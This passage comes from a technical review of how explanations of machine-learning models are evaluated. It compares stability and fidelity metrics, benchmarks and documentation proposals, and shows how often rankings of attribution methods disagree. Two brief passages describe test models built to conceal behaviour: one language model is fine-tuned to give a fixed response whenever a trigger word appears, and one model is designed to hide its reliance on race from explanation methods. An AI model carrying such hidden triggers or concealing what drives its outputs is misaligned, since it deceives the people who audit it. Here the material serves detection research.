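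| Attribution | At x = 0.99 | At x = 1.01 | Change divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Difference from f(0) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Gradient averaged over all points within 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 5 |
| Always 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The gradient is exact at both points but is the least stable of the four. The difference from f(0) is also exact, but it measures something else and is 100 times as stable. If the inputs were 0.999 and 1.001, the gradient's ratio would rise to 500. Max-sensitivity avoids this growth but depends on the radius. At x = 0.95, the gradient's max-sensitivity is 1 for a radius of 0.1, which reaches past the bend, and 0 for a radius of 0.01.

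The averaged gradient in the table is a simple form of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad, and of a variant of LIME, is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit, so more smoothing improves the guaranteed stability. With the same σ, the guarantee is weaker for a steeper model.

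Smoothing can improve both stability and fidelity. Yeh and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, where it cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They also proved that an explanation that varies much more sharply than the model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby, so instability can be a sign of low fidelity.

The function above shows why both scores can improve. For random changes of up to 0.1 in either direction from x = 0.99, the single slope with the lowest infidelity is about 0.43. The averaged gradient of 0.45 is much closer to that than the exact gradient of 0. For changes smaller than 0.01, the function stays flat, so the exact gradient is exactly right and the averaged one is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the tension is between fidelity at the input itself and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood,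 and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed.

An explanation can still score well on one measure and badly on the other. Yeh and colleagues compared seven explanations on ImageNet photographs, including one designed to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed. That explanation had the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, which differs from image to image. They think an engineer debugging the classifier should see that noise, even though this makes the explanations unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the images needs the features that consistently matter, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

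### Repeated explanations of business processes

*Evaluating Stability of Post-hoc Explanations for Business Process Predictions* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested stability across repeated runs. Moreira and colleagues cited this paper when they named stability as a metric for attributions. Velmurugan's team reused the factory, hospital and lender records from its 2020 study and added logistic regression, a simpler model than XGBoost. The team explained each sampled case ten times with LIME and ten times with SHAP, then computed two scores.

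Stability by subset measures whether the same features come out on top each time, counting only features with weights in the top quarter of the range. It runs from 0 to 1. Stability by weight uses the weights of all the features:

stability by weight = 1 − average over features of (variance of the weight / |mean weight|)

Its maximum is also 1, but it has no minimum.

SHAP scored 1 on both measures in every experiment. This was expected because the team used versions of SHAP that work directly from the model without random sampling, and any algorithm without randomness would score 1 regardless of what it returned. LIME's average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.98 on the subset measure and from −0.30 to 0.98 on the weight measure. Its top features were more stable for logistic regression than for XGBoost in all nine combinations of dataset and data preparation.

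LIME also became less stable as the number of columns grew, since its random copies cover a wider table more thinly. For XGBoost on the lender's records, stability by subset was 0.81 when the team summarised each case in 133 columns. It fell to 0.20 when they gave every past event its own columns, for a total of up to 1,257.

The two measures sometimes conflict. For one logistic regression on the factory records, LIME scored 0.84 by subset and −0.08 by weight. The weight formula may be partly responsible, because it divides a variance by a mean and so depends on the units. A feature with a mean weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 contributes a score of 0.975. If we express the same weights in percentage points, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 5 and the score is −1.5. A single feature with a mean weight near zero can also greatly lower the average.

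LIME's highest scores in the study, 0.98 on both measures, are misleading. They came from logistic regression on the factory records, where LIME gave every feature a weight of zero in about 60% of cases. The team counted a case as perfectly stable if all ten explanations were empty, so the problem Yeh and colleagues had described in theory, that a constant explanation scores well, occurred in practice. An empty explanation can be correct, and many of those on the lender's records came from models that predicted the same outcome for nearly every case. But the factory models were accurate and predicted both outcomes, and the team could not identify why their explanations were empty.

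A stability score means little outside its own setup, as a comparison with the team's 2020 study shows. For XGBoost on the factory records, with one model for all cases, LIME's stability by subset was 0.72 in 2020 and 0.40 in 2021. Between the studies, the team replaced a fixed list of the top ten features with the top quarter of the range. That change can't fully explain the drop, because stability by weight also fell, from 0.95 to 0.55, with the same formula. The prepared data had also changed slightly.

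In the 2020 study, Velmurugan and colleagues also measured fidelity and found no pattern linking it to stability. SHAP was perfectly stable but had only low to moderate fidelity. LIME was least stable on the hospital records, yet its fidelity there was similar to its fidelity elsewhere. They suggest this was because they pooled ten explanations and tested the features that appeared most often. If so, the score measures the fidelity of the pooled explanation, and a user who runs LIME once may get a less faithful one.

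### Complexity, human annotations and randomisation

Evaluators often report other properties alongside fidelity and stability. The most basic is complexity, for instance the number of features with a nonzero weight. Shorter explanations score better because people can take them in easily, but they may leave out features the model uses, and an empty explanation gets the best score. In the three-feature model of the previous section, attribution B is simpler than A because it includes only x₃, but it doesn't account for the drop of 0.6 when the evaluator removes both x₁ and x₂.

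Agreement with human annotations is much more widely used. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the largest group of metrics, with 119 references, compares explanations with datasets that mark the supposedly correct features. Some of these datasets are artificial, and people marked the others. One common score divides the area where the explanation and the human marking overlap by the total area they cover.

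Such a score is high when the explanation matches what people consider relevant, which may differ from what the model uses. Yeh and colleagues, who were studying a different question, made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two models on them, both more than 95% accurate. One relied only on the image and the other only on the caption. If annotators had outlined the animal, a correct explanation of the caption model would have scored zero. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a map that always marks the centre of the picture can score well, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

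Randomisation checks test whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Sarpong and Commey's survey describes two that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the model check, the evaluator replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, either layer by layer or cumulatively. In the data check, the evaluator trains a network on shuffled labels. The explanations should change substantially in both cases. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods that produce sharp-looking maps, failed the model check.

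A constant explanation fails these checks, so they complement stability tests. But a map of fresh random noise passes them because it changes completely each time. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the checks necessary but not sufficient, and add that the results depend on the implementation, the network and the dataset.

The result of a test can depend on whether it takes minus signs into account. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. A method passes if its explanation changes, which gives a low correlation. For the gradient, the correlation was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 without them. All five methods they tested passed with signs, but without them the correlation was above 0.5 for every method except the one designed to minimise infidelity, which had a correlation of 0.28.

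A correct explanation can also change too little when the network's weights are randomised. If the baseline value is black, the black background of a handwritten digit contributes exactly zero in any network, trained or random. The correct maps for the two networks then agree on most of the image, and a test that requires a large change would reject both.

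## How much do rankings of attribution methods depend on the metric and the setup?

The examples so far prove that metrics can rank the same explanations differently, but they don't show how often this happens with trained models. Between 2019 and 2024, several teams measured how often it happens by evaluating the same attribution methods with many metrics, on many networks and datasets. A ranking can change because of the metric, its settings, or the model and data. Most of the experiments vary more than one of these at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

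### An early test of reliability

Psychologists check that a test gives consistent results before they ask whether it measures the right thing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) applies this standard to fidelity metrics for image explanations. It treats each image as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods, so a reliable metric should produce similar rankings from one image to the next.

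In one study, researchers trained a single network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge filter. One metric was a deletion test that removed up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important. The other metric changed pixels one at a time and correlated the attributions with the resulting changes in the output.

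Krippendorff's α measures how well the rankings agree across images. It is 1 when every image produces the same ranking and 0 when the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider rankings unreliable when α is below 0.65. The highest α in the study was 0.48, partly because the edge filter's rank varied little. Without the filter, the highest was 0.37, and α for the single-pixel metric never exceeded 0.09.

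An average can be reliable even when α is low. With 10,000 images, each method's mean score was very precise. But someone who wants to understand one prediction can't assume that the method with the best mean gives the most faithful map for that image.

The averages also depended on the order in which pixels were removed. When Tomsett and colleagues painted over pixels with the average colour, starting with the most important, the best method was gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. When they started with the least important pixels, gradient × input came last and the edge filter was one of the two best. An edge filter gives low scores to flat areas of colour, and painting those with the average colour removes little information.

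They also compared the two removal orders image by image with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ. The correlation ranged from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP. It should be negative, because a good explanation produces a large drop in the model's score when the important pixels are removed first and a small drop when the unimportant ones are. Some images are probably easy to disrupt whichever pixels the evaluator removes, so the score partly measures the image instead of the explanation.

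Tomsett and colleagues stressed that an experiment on one network shows only that such metrics can be unreliable. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) extended the test to many more metrics and several image datasets. Most metrics again ranked methods inconsistently, and their consistency varied between datasets. The study therefore recommends running a small pilot for each new use, with many metrics on a few images, instead of relying on a general benchmark.

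### Same explanations, different metrics

In 2023, Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, compared five metrics on nine image classifiers and five text models. Their results for ResNet-50 include a random map as a control:

| Explanation | Drop when the most important pixels go first (higher is better) | Area between the two removal curves (higher is better) | Similarity to explanations of other models (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Finding planted patches (higher is better) |
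|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | **0.424** | **0.835** | 2.496 | **1.000** |
| Integrated Gradients | **0.709** | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | **2.323** | 0.998 |

Grad-CAM marks broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. Each of the three real methods ranks first on at least one metric.

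The random map helps to show what each metric can distinguish. On the simple removal test, Grad-CAM scores barely better than the random map, at 0.628 against 0.599. The gap is much larger when the metric is the area between the two removal curves. The planted-patch test uses specially trained networks for which the correct answer is known. It separates the three real methods from the random map but can't rank them, because all three get almost perfect scores.

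Across all pairs of model and method, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the area measure and similarity to other models' explanations. Infidelity had a correlation of −0.59 with that similarity and −0.44 with the area measure. Lower infidelity is better, so these three metrics broadly agree. The simple removal test was almost unrelated to infidelity (−0.06) and to similarity (−0.01). These correlations pool scores from different models, so they may partly reflect that some models are easier to explain. Two metrics with a correlation of 0.58 could also still rank the methods differently on any one model.

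Stassin and colleagues found that some pairs of metrics are nearly interchangeable. Max-sensitivity and a variant that averages over neighbours, for example, gave almost the same ranking in all three setups, with Kendall's τ between 0.88 and 1, so an evaluator loses little by using only one of them. No pair of fidelity metrics, however, correlated significantly in every setup. Two that both measure how attributions correlate with drops in the model's output agreed for two networks on ImageNet, with τ of 0.82 and 0.73, but not on CIFAR-10.

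Most of this evidence comes from images. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared fidelity metrics for individual predictions on tabular data and found that they disagree there too, which leaves users unsure which explanation to choose.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest of these comparisons. The benchmark covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure fidelity, six stability and three complexity. It includes photographs and other two-dimensional images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds (objects represented as points in space), with three datasets and three networks for each kind of data. This gave 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

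For each method, they tested whether the ranks it received from different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, the ranks were closer than random in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input and two other methods.

The fidelity metrics agreed about Kernel SHAP mainly because nine of the 11 ranked it 13th or lower. Klein and colleagues gave it only ten altered copies of each image from which to estimate the weights of roughly 200 patches, so the low ranks may reflect a poor setting rather than a poor method. LIME had the same limit and similarly bad results.

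A metric can favour a method that resembles it. Occlusion blanks out large squares of an image, so its scores can't distinguish the pixels within a square. It came third of 17 when the evaluator perturbed whole regions, but 15th on deletion and 16th on a similar test called pixel flipping, both of which remove much smaller sets of pixels. Li and colleagues suspected that LIME has a similar advantage on text, because it perturbs inputs in much the same way as their removal metrics do.

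Stability metrics can disagree just as sharply. Integrated Gradients was the most stable method on images by both the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but it ranked 11th or 12th by three newer metrics. These relate the change in the explanation to changes in the input, the network's internal values or its output.

The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust the result because all three treat each pixel separately. The metrics therefore count one compact region as more complex than a few scattered dots, although a person would probably find the region easier to read. Because they share this flaw, their agreement doesn't show that they measure complexity correctly.

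Whether a change to an attribution method appears to improve it can also depend on the test. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad performed notably well in the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, but when Klein and colleagues applied SmoothGrad and VarGrad without retraining, they found no substantial gain in fidelity or stability.

Two experiments found similar disagreement for language models' written explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics gave opposite results on about 48% of questions from a commonsense reasoning dataset. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports only fair agreement between two classifiers that judged models' written reasoning. These metrics don't score feature attributions, so the results show that the problem extends beyond attributions but don't show that it is worse for them.

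### Same metric, different settings

To isolate the effect of a setting, an evaluator has to keep the explanations and the metric fixed. Tomsett and colleagues did this when they filled the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. The best method changed from gradient × input to SHAP, though the order of removal was the same. The highest α for removing important pixels first fell from 0.48 to 0.22. For individual images, the rank correlation between the two versions of the metric ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 across explanation methods.

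The baseline value also affects how far two metrics agree. Stassin and colleagues compared deletion with a metric that restores features from least to most important and measures how steadily the model's output rises. With white as the baseline, τ between the two was −0.67, so they gave mostly opposite rankings. When the baseline values were drawn uniformly from each image's own range, τ was −0.01, so the rankings had almost no correlation.

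The LATEC results are harder to interpret because Klein and colleagues used different baselines for different metrics. On images, they replaced removed areas with black for deletion-style tests such as pixel flipping, with random values for region perturbation, and with the average colour for a test that removes segments. When two of these metrics disagree, part of the difference may come from the baseline rather than the metric's definition.

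They also adjusted settings for each dataset. For insertion, the starting blur was 24 times as wide for retinal scans as for ImageNet photographs. If a metric gave nearly the same score to every method, they retuned it. They finished tuning before ranking any methods, so they couldn't adjust the metrics to favour one, but this kind of tuning may exaggerate small differences between methods.

### Same metric, different models and data

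In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues presented Meta-Rank, a benchmark that focuses on this third source of variation. They tested eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four image datasets, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. They did not pair every network with every dataset, so this gave 26 test cases. In each one, they ranked the methods by how quickly the network's accuracy fell.

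They then computed Spearman correlations between the rankings and called anything above 0.8 strong:

| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation did very well for the VGG-19 network on ImageNet but ranked third from last for the same type of network on photographs of food.

The threshold of 0.8 is demanding with only eight methods. If one method drops from first to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Two rankings can therefore miss the threshold for "strong" correlation even though they order most methods the same way, but in this example the top-ranked method changes.

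Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, the procedure that Rong and colleagues had designed to make the two removal orders agree. They tested both orders on two network-dataset pairs and found no strong correlations between rankings. This is a small test, but it suggests that the consistency Rong and colleagues reported may not extend to more varied models and data.

Rankings were much steadier within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 network trained on satellite photographs, Duan and colleagues compared the rankings after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. The final ranking was almost the same as those after 100 and 150 passes, for both removal orders. The rankings are therefore not just noise, which would have reshuffled them at each checkpoint. An evaluator needs to choose the network carefully, but probably doesn't need to worry about exactly when training stopped.

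Li and colleagues found that the methods that do well can differ even between closely related networks. When they averaged their five metrics, Integrated Gradients did well for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 but not for the smaller ResNet-50. No method did consistently well within any of the three model families they tested.

Klein and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in LATEC. Rankings mostly held across datasets and networks when the kind of data stayed the same. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer. Moving from images to scans or point clouds changed the rankings much more.

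Much of this conflict may come from how the two teams summarised their results. Duan and colleagues compared the rankings from different removal tests. Klein and colleagues compared datasets using each method's average rank over many metrics, and averages vary less than individual ranks. LATEC also includes several methods that nearly always do badly, which makes any two rankings look more alike. Perhaps broad differences between good and bad methods carry over to new data but the order of the leading methods does not.

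### Combining the rankings

Both benchmarks from 2024 respond to disagreement by combining results. Duan and colleagues count how often method p outranks method q over all test cases and convert that share P into log odds:

κₚ − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P))

Here κ is a method's overall score. If method p beats another method in 20 of the 26 cases, the difference between their scores should be log(20/6), or about 1.2. The scores are fitted to all the pairs together. Gradient × input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07, while deconvolution scored −3.97. The gap between the top two corresponds to winning only about 56% of cases, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which of them will do better on a new network, but a much more reliable reason to avoid deconvolution.

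Klein and colleagues criticise the common practice of averaging a few metrics' scores, because the metrics have different scales and one extreme value can dominate. Their scheme has four steps:

1. For each metric, take a method's median score in every pairing of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians and rank the methods, which gives one ranking per metric.
3. Average each method's ranks over all the metrics for one criterion, such as fidelity.
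4. Report the standard deviation of those ranks next to the average.

The standard deviation matters for methods like occlusion, because the average rank hides how much the individual ranks disagree. Occlusion's average fidelity rank on images is about 9 of 17, but its individual ranks run from 2 to 16, with a standard deviation of about 5.

Under this scheme, Expected Gradients did best overall on fidelity and stability. It works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines taken from a sample of inputs, so the user doesn't have to choose a single one. None of the 18 earlier studies that Klein and colleagues reviewed had tested it. Each study covered a small selection of methods, and the selections differed, so a good method could easily go untested. A protocol with a fixed list of methods would have the same weakness unless someone kept the list up to date.

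Expected Gradients had the worst fidelity of the 11 methods that could be applied to convolutional networks on point clouds. On images, it led in stability, but the size of its lead depends on how the metrics are counted. It ranked first on all three of the newer stability metrics, which nearly duplicate one another, and between sixth and ninth on the other three. Counting the three near-duplicates as one metric would worsen its average rank from 4.2 to about 5.8 and reduce its lead from 1.3 places to about half a place.

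Whether it makes sense to average ranks across metrics depends on why the metrics disagree. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish between different indicators of one agreed quantity and different specifications of what to measure. Researchers can settle a disagreement between indicators by validating them, for instance by checking whether they converge, and averaging several may then reduce the error. But if fidelity metrics mostly differ in specification, as Shanklin and colleagues think, an average rank combines measurements of different things, and adding more metrics won't make it converge on the correct ranking.

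The two benchmarks also give different overall rankings. Six methods appear in both, and LATEC has a separate fidelity ranking for convolutional networks on images, the same kind of network and data that Meta-Rank uses:

| Method | Order in Meta-Rank | Order in LATEC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 4 | 5 (tie) |
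| LRP | 5 | 5 (tie) |
| Guided backpropagation | 6 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.35. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are in the top half of both, and the plain gradient and LRP are in the bottom half of both. Gradient × input and guided backpropagation account for most of the difference. The benchmarks share ImageNet and a set of satellite photographs, but they differ in their other data, most of their networks and their metrics. Klein and colleagues also discarded all negative attributions to compare every method on equal terms. This changes the maps of methods such as gradient × input before any metric scores them.

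## Why has no proposed protocol become the common one?

LATEC and Meta-Rank respond to the disagreement by combining ranks. Other researchers have sorted the existing metrics into a common scheme, written shared software, built models simple enough to have a known correct explanation, or designed forms for documenting metrics. Each of these settles some parts of a protocol and leaves the rest to whoever runs the study. Researchers also dispute whether one protocol could suit every use of explanations.

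### Sorting the metrics

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. About a third of those 312 papers supported their method with only a few convincing examples, and about a fifth tested it on people. Examples are weak evidence because a strange-looking explanation may misrepresent a sensible model or correctly represent a model that has learned something strange.

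Nauta and colleagues named twelve properties of a good explanation and collected ways to measure them. Six concern the explanation's content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity. Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, while context, coherence and controllability concern the user. Correctness is close to what other papers call fidelity, and continuity is stability across similar inputs. They intended the measurements to produce a profile of how far a method satisfies each property rather than a single verdict.

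Such a list helps authors notice what they have left out, but they still decide which properties to test and how. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on explaining time-series classifiers, uses the list and covers five of its twelve properties. One of them is coherence, which it measures by checking whether different explanation methods agree. Nauta and colleagues class coherence as a property that concerns the user, but this test involves no users. Two methods with the same flaw would also pass it.

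The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, whose journal version was published in January 2026, is the largest of these schemes. It sorted metrics from 362 papers into 41 groups, reduced the twelve properties to seven, and classified each group by the type of explanation it suits and by how much the evaluator has to alter the input or the model. The counts show how scattered the field is. Eighteen of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly. The median group draws on only five papers, and eight groups draw on just one.

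Dembinsky and colleagues did not run any of the metrics, so their scheme doesn't show which ones work or which ones contradict each other. They also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. They advise practitioners to decide which properties matter for their goal, choose several complementary metrics with reasonable settings, and compare the results with those for a random explanation. This advice is sensible, but two teams could follow all of it and still have no metric in common.

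### Shared software

Toolkits go further, because two teams that run the same code with the same settings on the same model will get the same score, apart from any random sampling. Quantus and OpenXAI are among the most popular. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes Quantus as a Python package with more than 30 metrics and no datasets of its own. It therefore standardises how to compute a metric but not what to compute it on. OpenXAI also supplies real datasets and models trained on them, so it covers more of the protocol.

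OpenXAI can also generate artificial data in clusters with a known structure. The correct attributions can be derived mathematically for the most accurate possible model of such data. But a trained model is rarely that accurate, and an explanation that faithfully describes its mistakes would differ from those attributions.

There are also many toolkits. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that found 86 metrics spread over 17 toolkits, so a team that wants to use standard software still has to decide which toolkit to treat as the standard.

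### Tests with known answers

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations the way developers test software, by running a simple case and checking that the output meets a requirement. One of its tests uses a model that learns to output 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The two symptoms play identical roles, so an explanation passes if it gives them equal importance. In a second version, the model adds 10 if the patient has a cough, and an explanation passes if it ranks the cough as more important.

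Belaid and colleagues left out any test for which two opposite explanations could both be considered correct. Their tests also check only patterns, such as "equal" or "larger", not exact values. These choices make the tests hard to dispute, but they exclude the cases on which the fidelity metrics disagree. In the three-feature model from earlier, attribution A gave the two substitute features 0.3 each and attribution B gave them 0 each, so both would pass a test for equal importance.

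One benchmarking study ran each method once, with default settings, to imitate how most data scientists use these tools. Someone who wanted to know how well a method can perform would tune it first, and might get a different ranking. Neither choice is wrong, which is one reason the settings are hard to standardise.

The benchmark groups 22 tests into five categories and averages the category scores into one number. LIME has the highest published average, 82.0%, followed by Kernel SHAP with 79.3%. But LIME's category scores are 89.0, 0, 99.7, 98.5 and 40.9, which average 65.6. The published average leaves out the zero, as do the averages for the two other entries with a zero. If we count the zeros, LIME falls from first to eighth of the 12 entries. If LIME had scored 11.1 in the category where it got zero, as Kernel SHAP did, its published average would have been lower, at 67.8.

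This category tests resistance to deliberate manipulation, using a model designed to hide its reliance on race from methods that query it with altered inputs. A random explanation scored 50%, compared with 11.1% for Kernel SHAP, because the manipulation can't affect an explanation that ignores the model.

Lee and colleagues wanted exact answers, so they set the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network has one simple behaviour. Two of their tests combine a number with an on/off switch. In the interaction test, the switch changes how much the number counts, as a credit model might count salary more for older applicants. In the conflict test, the switch cancels the number's effect.

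Suppose the two features are a number, 2, and a switch, which is on. In the interaction test, the weight is 3 when the switch is on and 1 when it is off, so the output is 3 × 2 = 6. In the conflict test, the weight is 3, but the switch reduces the output from 6 to 0. Lee and colleagues define the correct attributions by setting the two features to zero one after the other and crediting each with the resulting change in output.

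The interaction test removes the number first. The output falls from 6 to 0, and removing the switch then changes nothing, so the correct answer is 6 for the number and 0 for the switch. The conflict test removes the switch first. This raises the output from 0 to 6, so the switch gets −6, and removing the number then gives it +6. The table shows how the answers would change if the order were reversed.

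| Attribution (number, switch) | Interaction test | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the benchmark | 6, 0 | 6, −6 |
| Correct answer with the order reversed | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 6, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 4, 2 | 3, −3 |

Gradient × input is exactly right on the interaction test and badly wrong on the conflict test, and reversing the order would swap these results. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it is always partly wrong. The published errors fit this pattern. Gradient × input had an error of 0 on the interaction test and 0.175 on the conflict test, while a sampled version of the Shapley value had errors of 0.073 and 0.055. Building the network by hand removes any doubt about how the model works, but someone still has to decide how to divide credit between features that act together.

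It is also unclear how far the results apply to real models. Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data and repeated the tests:

| Error (lower is better) | Interaction, handmade | Interaction, trained | Conflict, handmade | Conflict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | **0.000** | 0.084 | 0.175 | **0.060** |
| Shapley value (sampled) | 0.073 | **0.074** | **0.055** | 0.068 |

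The clear winner on each handmade network roughly tied with the others on the trained networks, where the remaining differences were small compared with the variation over five training runs. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancelling effect over many neurons, which makes the gradient less likely to vanish. The trained networks were also imperfect, so the "correct" answers may not have been quite correct for them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on handmade networks may not represent real-world performance.

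Their experiment with text is a little more encouraging. They fine-tuned two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then checked how much credit each attribution method gave that word. The best method gave it all the credit in one version and only about 8% in the other, but the five methods ranked in the same order both times. The version with the clear results had lost most of its ability to solve school maths problems, so it was hardly typical.

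Tests like these may be most useful for finding bugs. DeepLIFT failed a test it should have passed easily, and Lee and colleagues traced the failure to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to 0. Two of the other tests have no known answer, so the benchmark uses infidelity and max-sensitivity for them instead.

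### Documenting metrics

Gipiškis and Kurasova set themselves a more modest goal with the XAI Evaluation Card, the form they proposed in May 2026. From eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025, they identified five recurring problems:

- Authors introduce metrics without stating which property they measure.
- Authors report results without the context in which they are valid.
- Few authors test how sensitive or stable a new metric is.
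- Authors rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
- Many metrics have no available code.

Anyone who proposes a metric would fill in a card that covers these points, along with ways to game the metric and situations where it fails. One field on the card is for stating which of two conflicting metrics should take priority, and why. In the example given, deletion takes priority over insertion if a safety audit needs to find the features the model can't work without. Stating a priority is more helpful than reporting both numbers because it ties the choice of metric to a purpose.

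The card does not prescribe any metric or test, and authors can mark a field as not applicable if they give a reason. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe it as a minimal standard that does not resolve deeper disagreements about what explanations should achieve. Their card for deletion mentions zeros, average values and blurring as possible replacements for removed pixels, so two studies could attach the same card, replace the pixels differently and get different rankings. Cards can also contain errors, and theirs was wrong about whether a high deletion score is good.

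### What official texts require

Public bodies have mostly endorsed explainability as a goal. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a European Union expert group (2019) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023), both of which treat it as a crucial part of trustworthy AI. These endorsements give companies a reason to explain their models, but no method for checking whether an explanation is good.

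Legal texts can be equally open. Bordt and colleagues examined the draft of the EU's AI Act under negotiation in 2022. It required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but didn't specify what this meant technically. They argue that the EU's data protection law contains no general right to an explanation, and that its demand for "meaningful information about the logic involved" is similarly vague. US lending law is more specific about what a lender must explain, but it also leaves the method open.

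### Who chooses the metrics

Researchers who have just invented an explanation method have little reason to adopt a common protocol. Dembinsky and colleagues found that new metrics usually appear in papers that introduce a new method. Belaid and colleagues observe that researchers often present a method together with tests that bring out its advantages over earlier work. For example, the same paper introduced the deletion and insertion metrics and the explanation method RISE.

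Researchers can choose metrics that favor their own method without being dishonest, because they design it around a particular idea of a good explanation and naturally measure that. With so many metrics available, most reasonable methods will probably do well on at least one, as all three did in the ResNet-50 results of Li and colleagues. A shared protocol would take away authors' freedom to choose their metrics, while most of the benefit would go to their readers.

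To get their own card adopted, Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding it to the reproducibility checklists that conferences already use, starting with specialist workshops, and letting language models draft the factual fields to save authors time. They think the strongest measure would be for reviewers to insist on the card. Pressure from reviewers would probably also be the strongest way to get a full protocol adopted.

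Once everyone uses the same metrics, researchers can design methods to score well on them. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. They point out that counterfactual methods are especially exposed, because many search for the smallest possible change and evaluators then score them on the size of that change.

### Could one protocol serve every use?

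Those who want a common protocol think more work can fix the present confusion. Nauta and colleagues hoped that a set of automated metrics would allow objective comparisons between methods. Dembinsky and colleagues want researchers to find out when metrics agree, set thresholds and study how to combine scores. They write that this could ideally lead to broadly accepted standards and protocols across models and tasks.

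Shanklin and colleagues doubt that a common protocol can work for fidelity, because requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't settle what it claims about the model. They therefore call fidelity an incompletely specified requirement and think the missing parts have to be specified for each use.

Their example is the notice that a US lender must send to an applicant it refuses. Since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders have had to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Under the official interpretation, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or use a particular method to choose the reasons. In 2025 the government withdrew its guidance on applying these rules to complex algorithms, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, but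 lenders must still give accurate reasons.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to generate the reasons automatically. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses the Shapley value to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

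Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this procedure the purpose of the notice can justify. That purpose is a fairly clear guide to choosing the reference profile. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant qualify next time. Both aims favour a comparison with someone who only just qualified, as in one of the two example methods in the official interpretation. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

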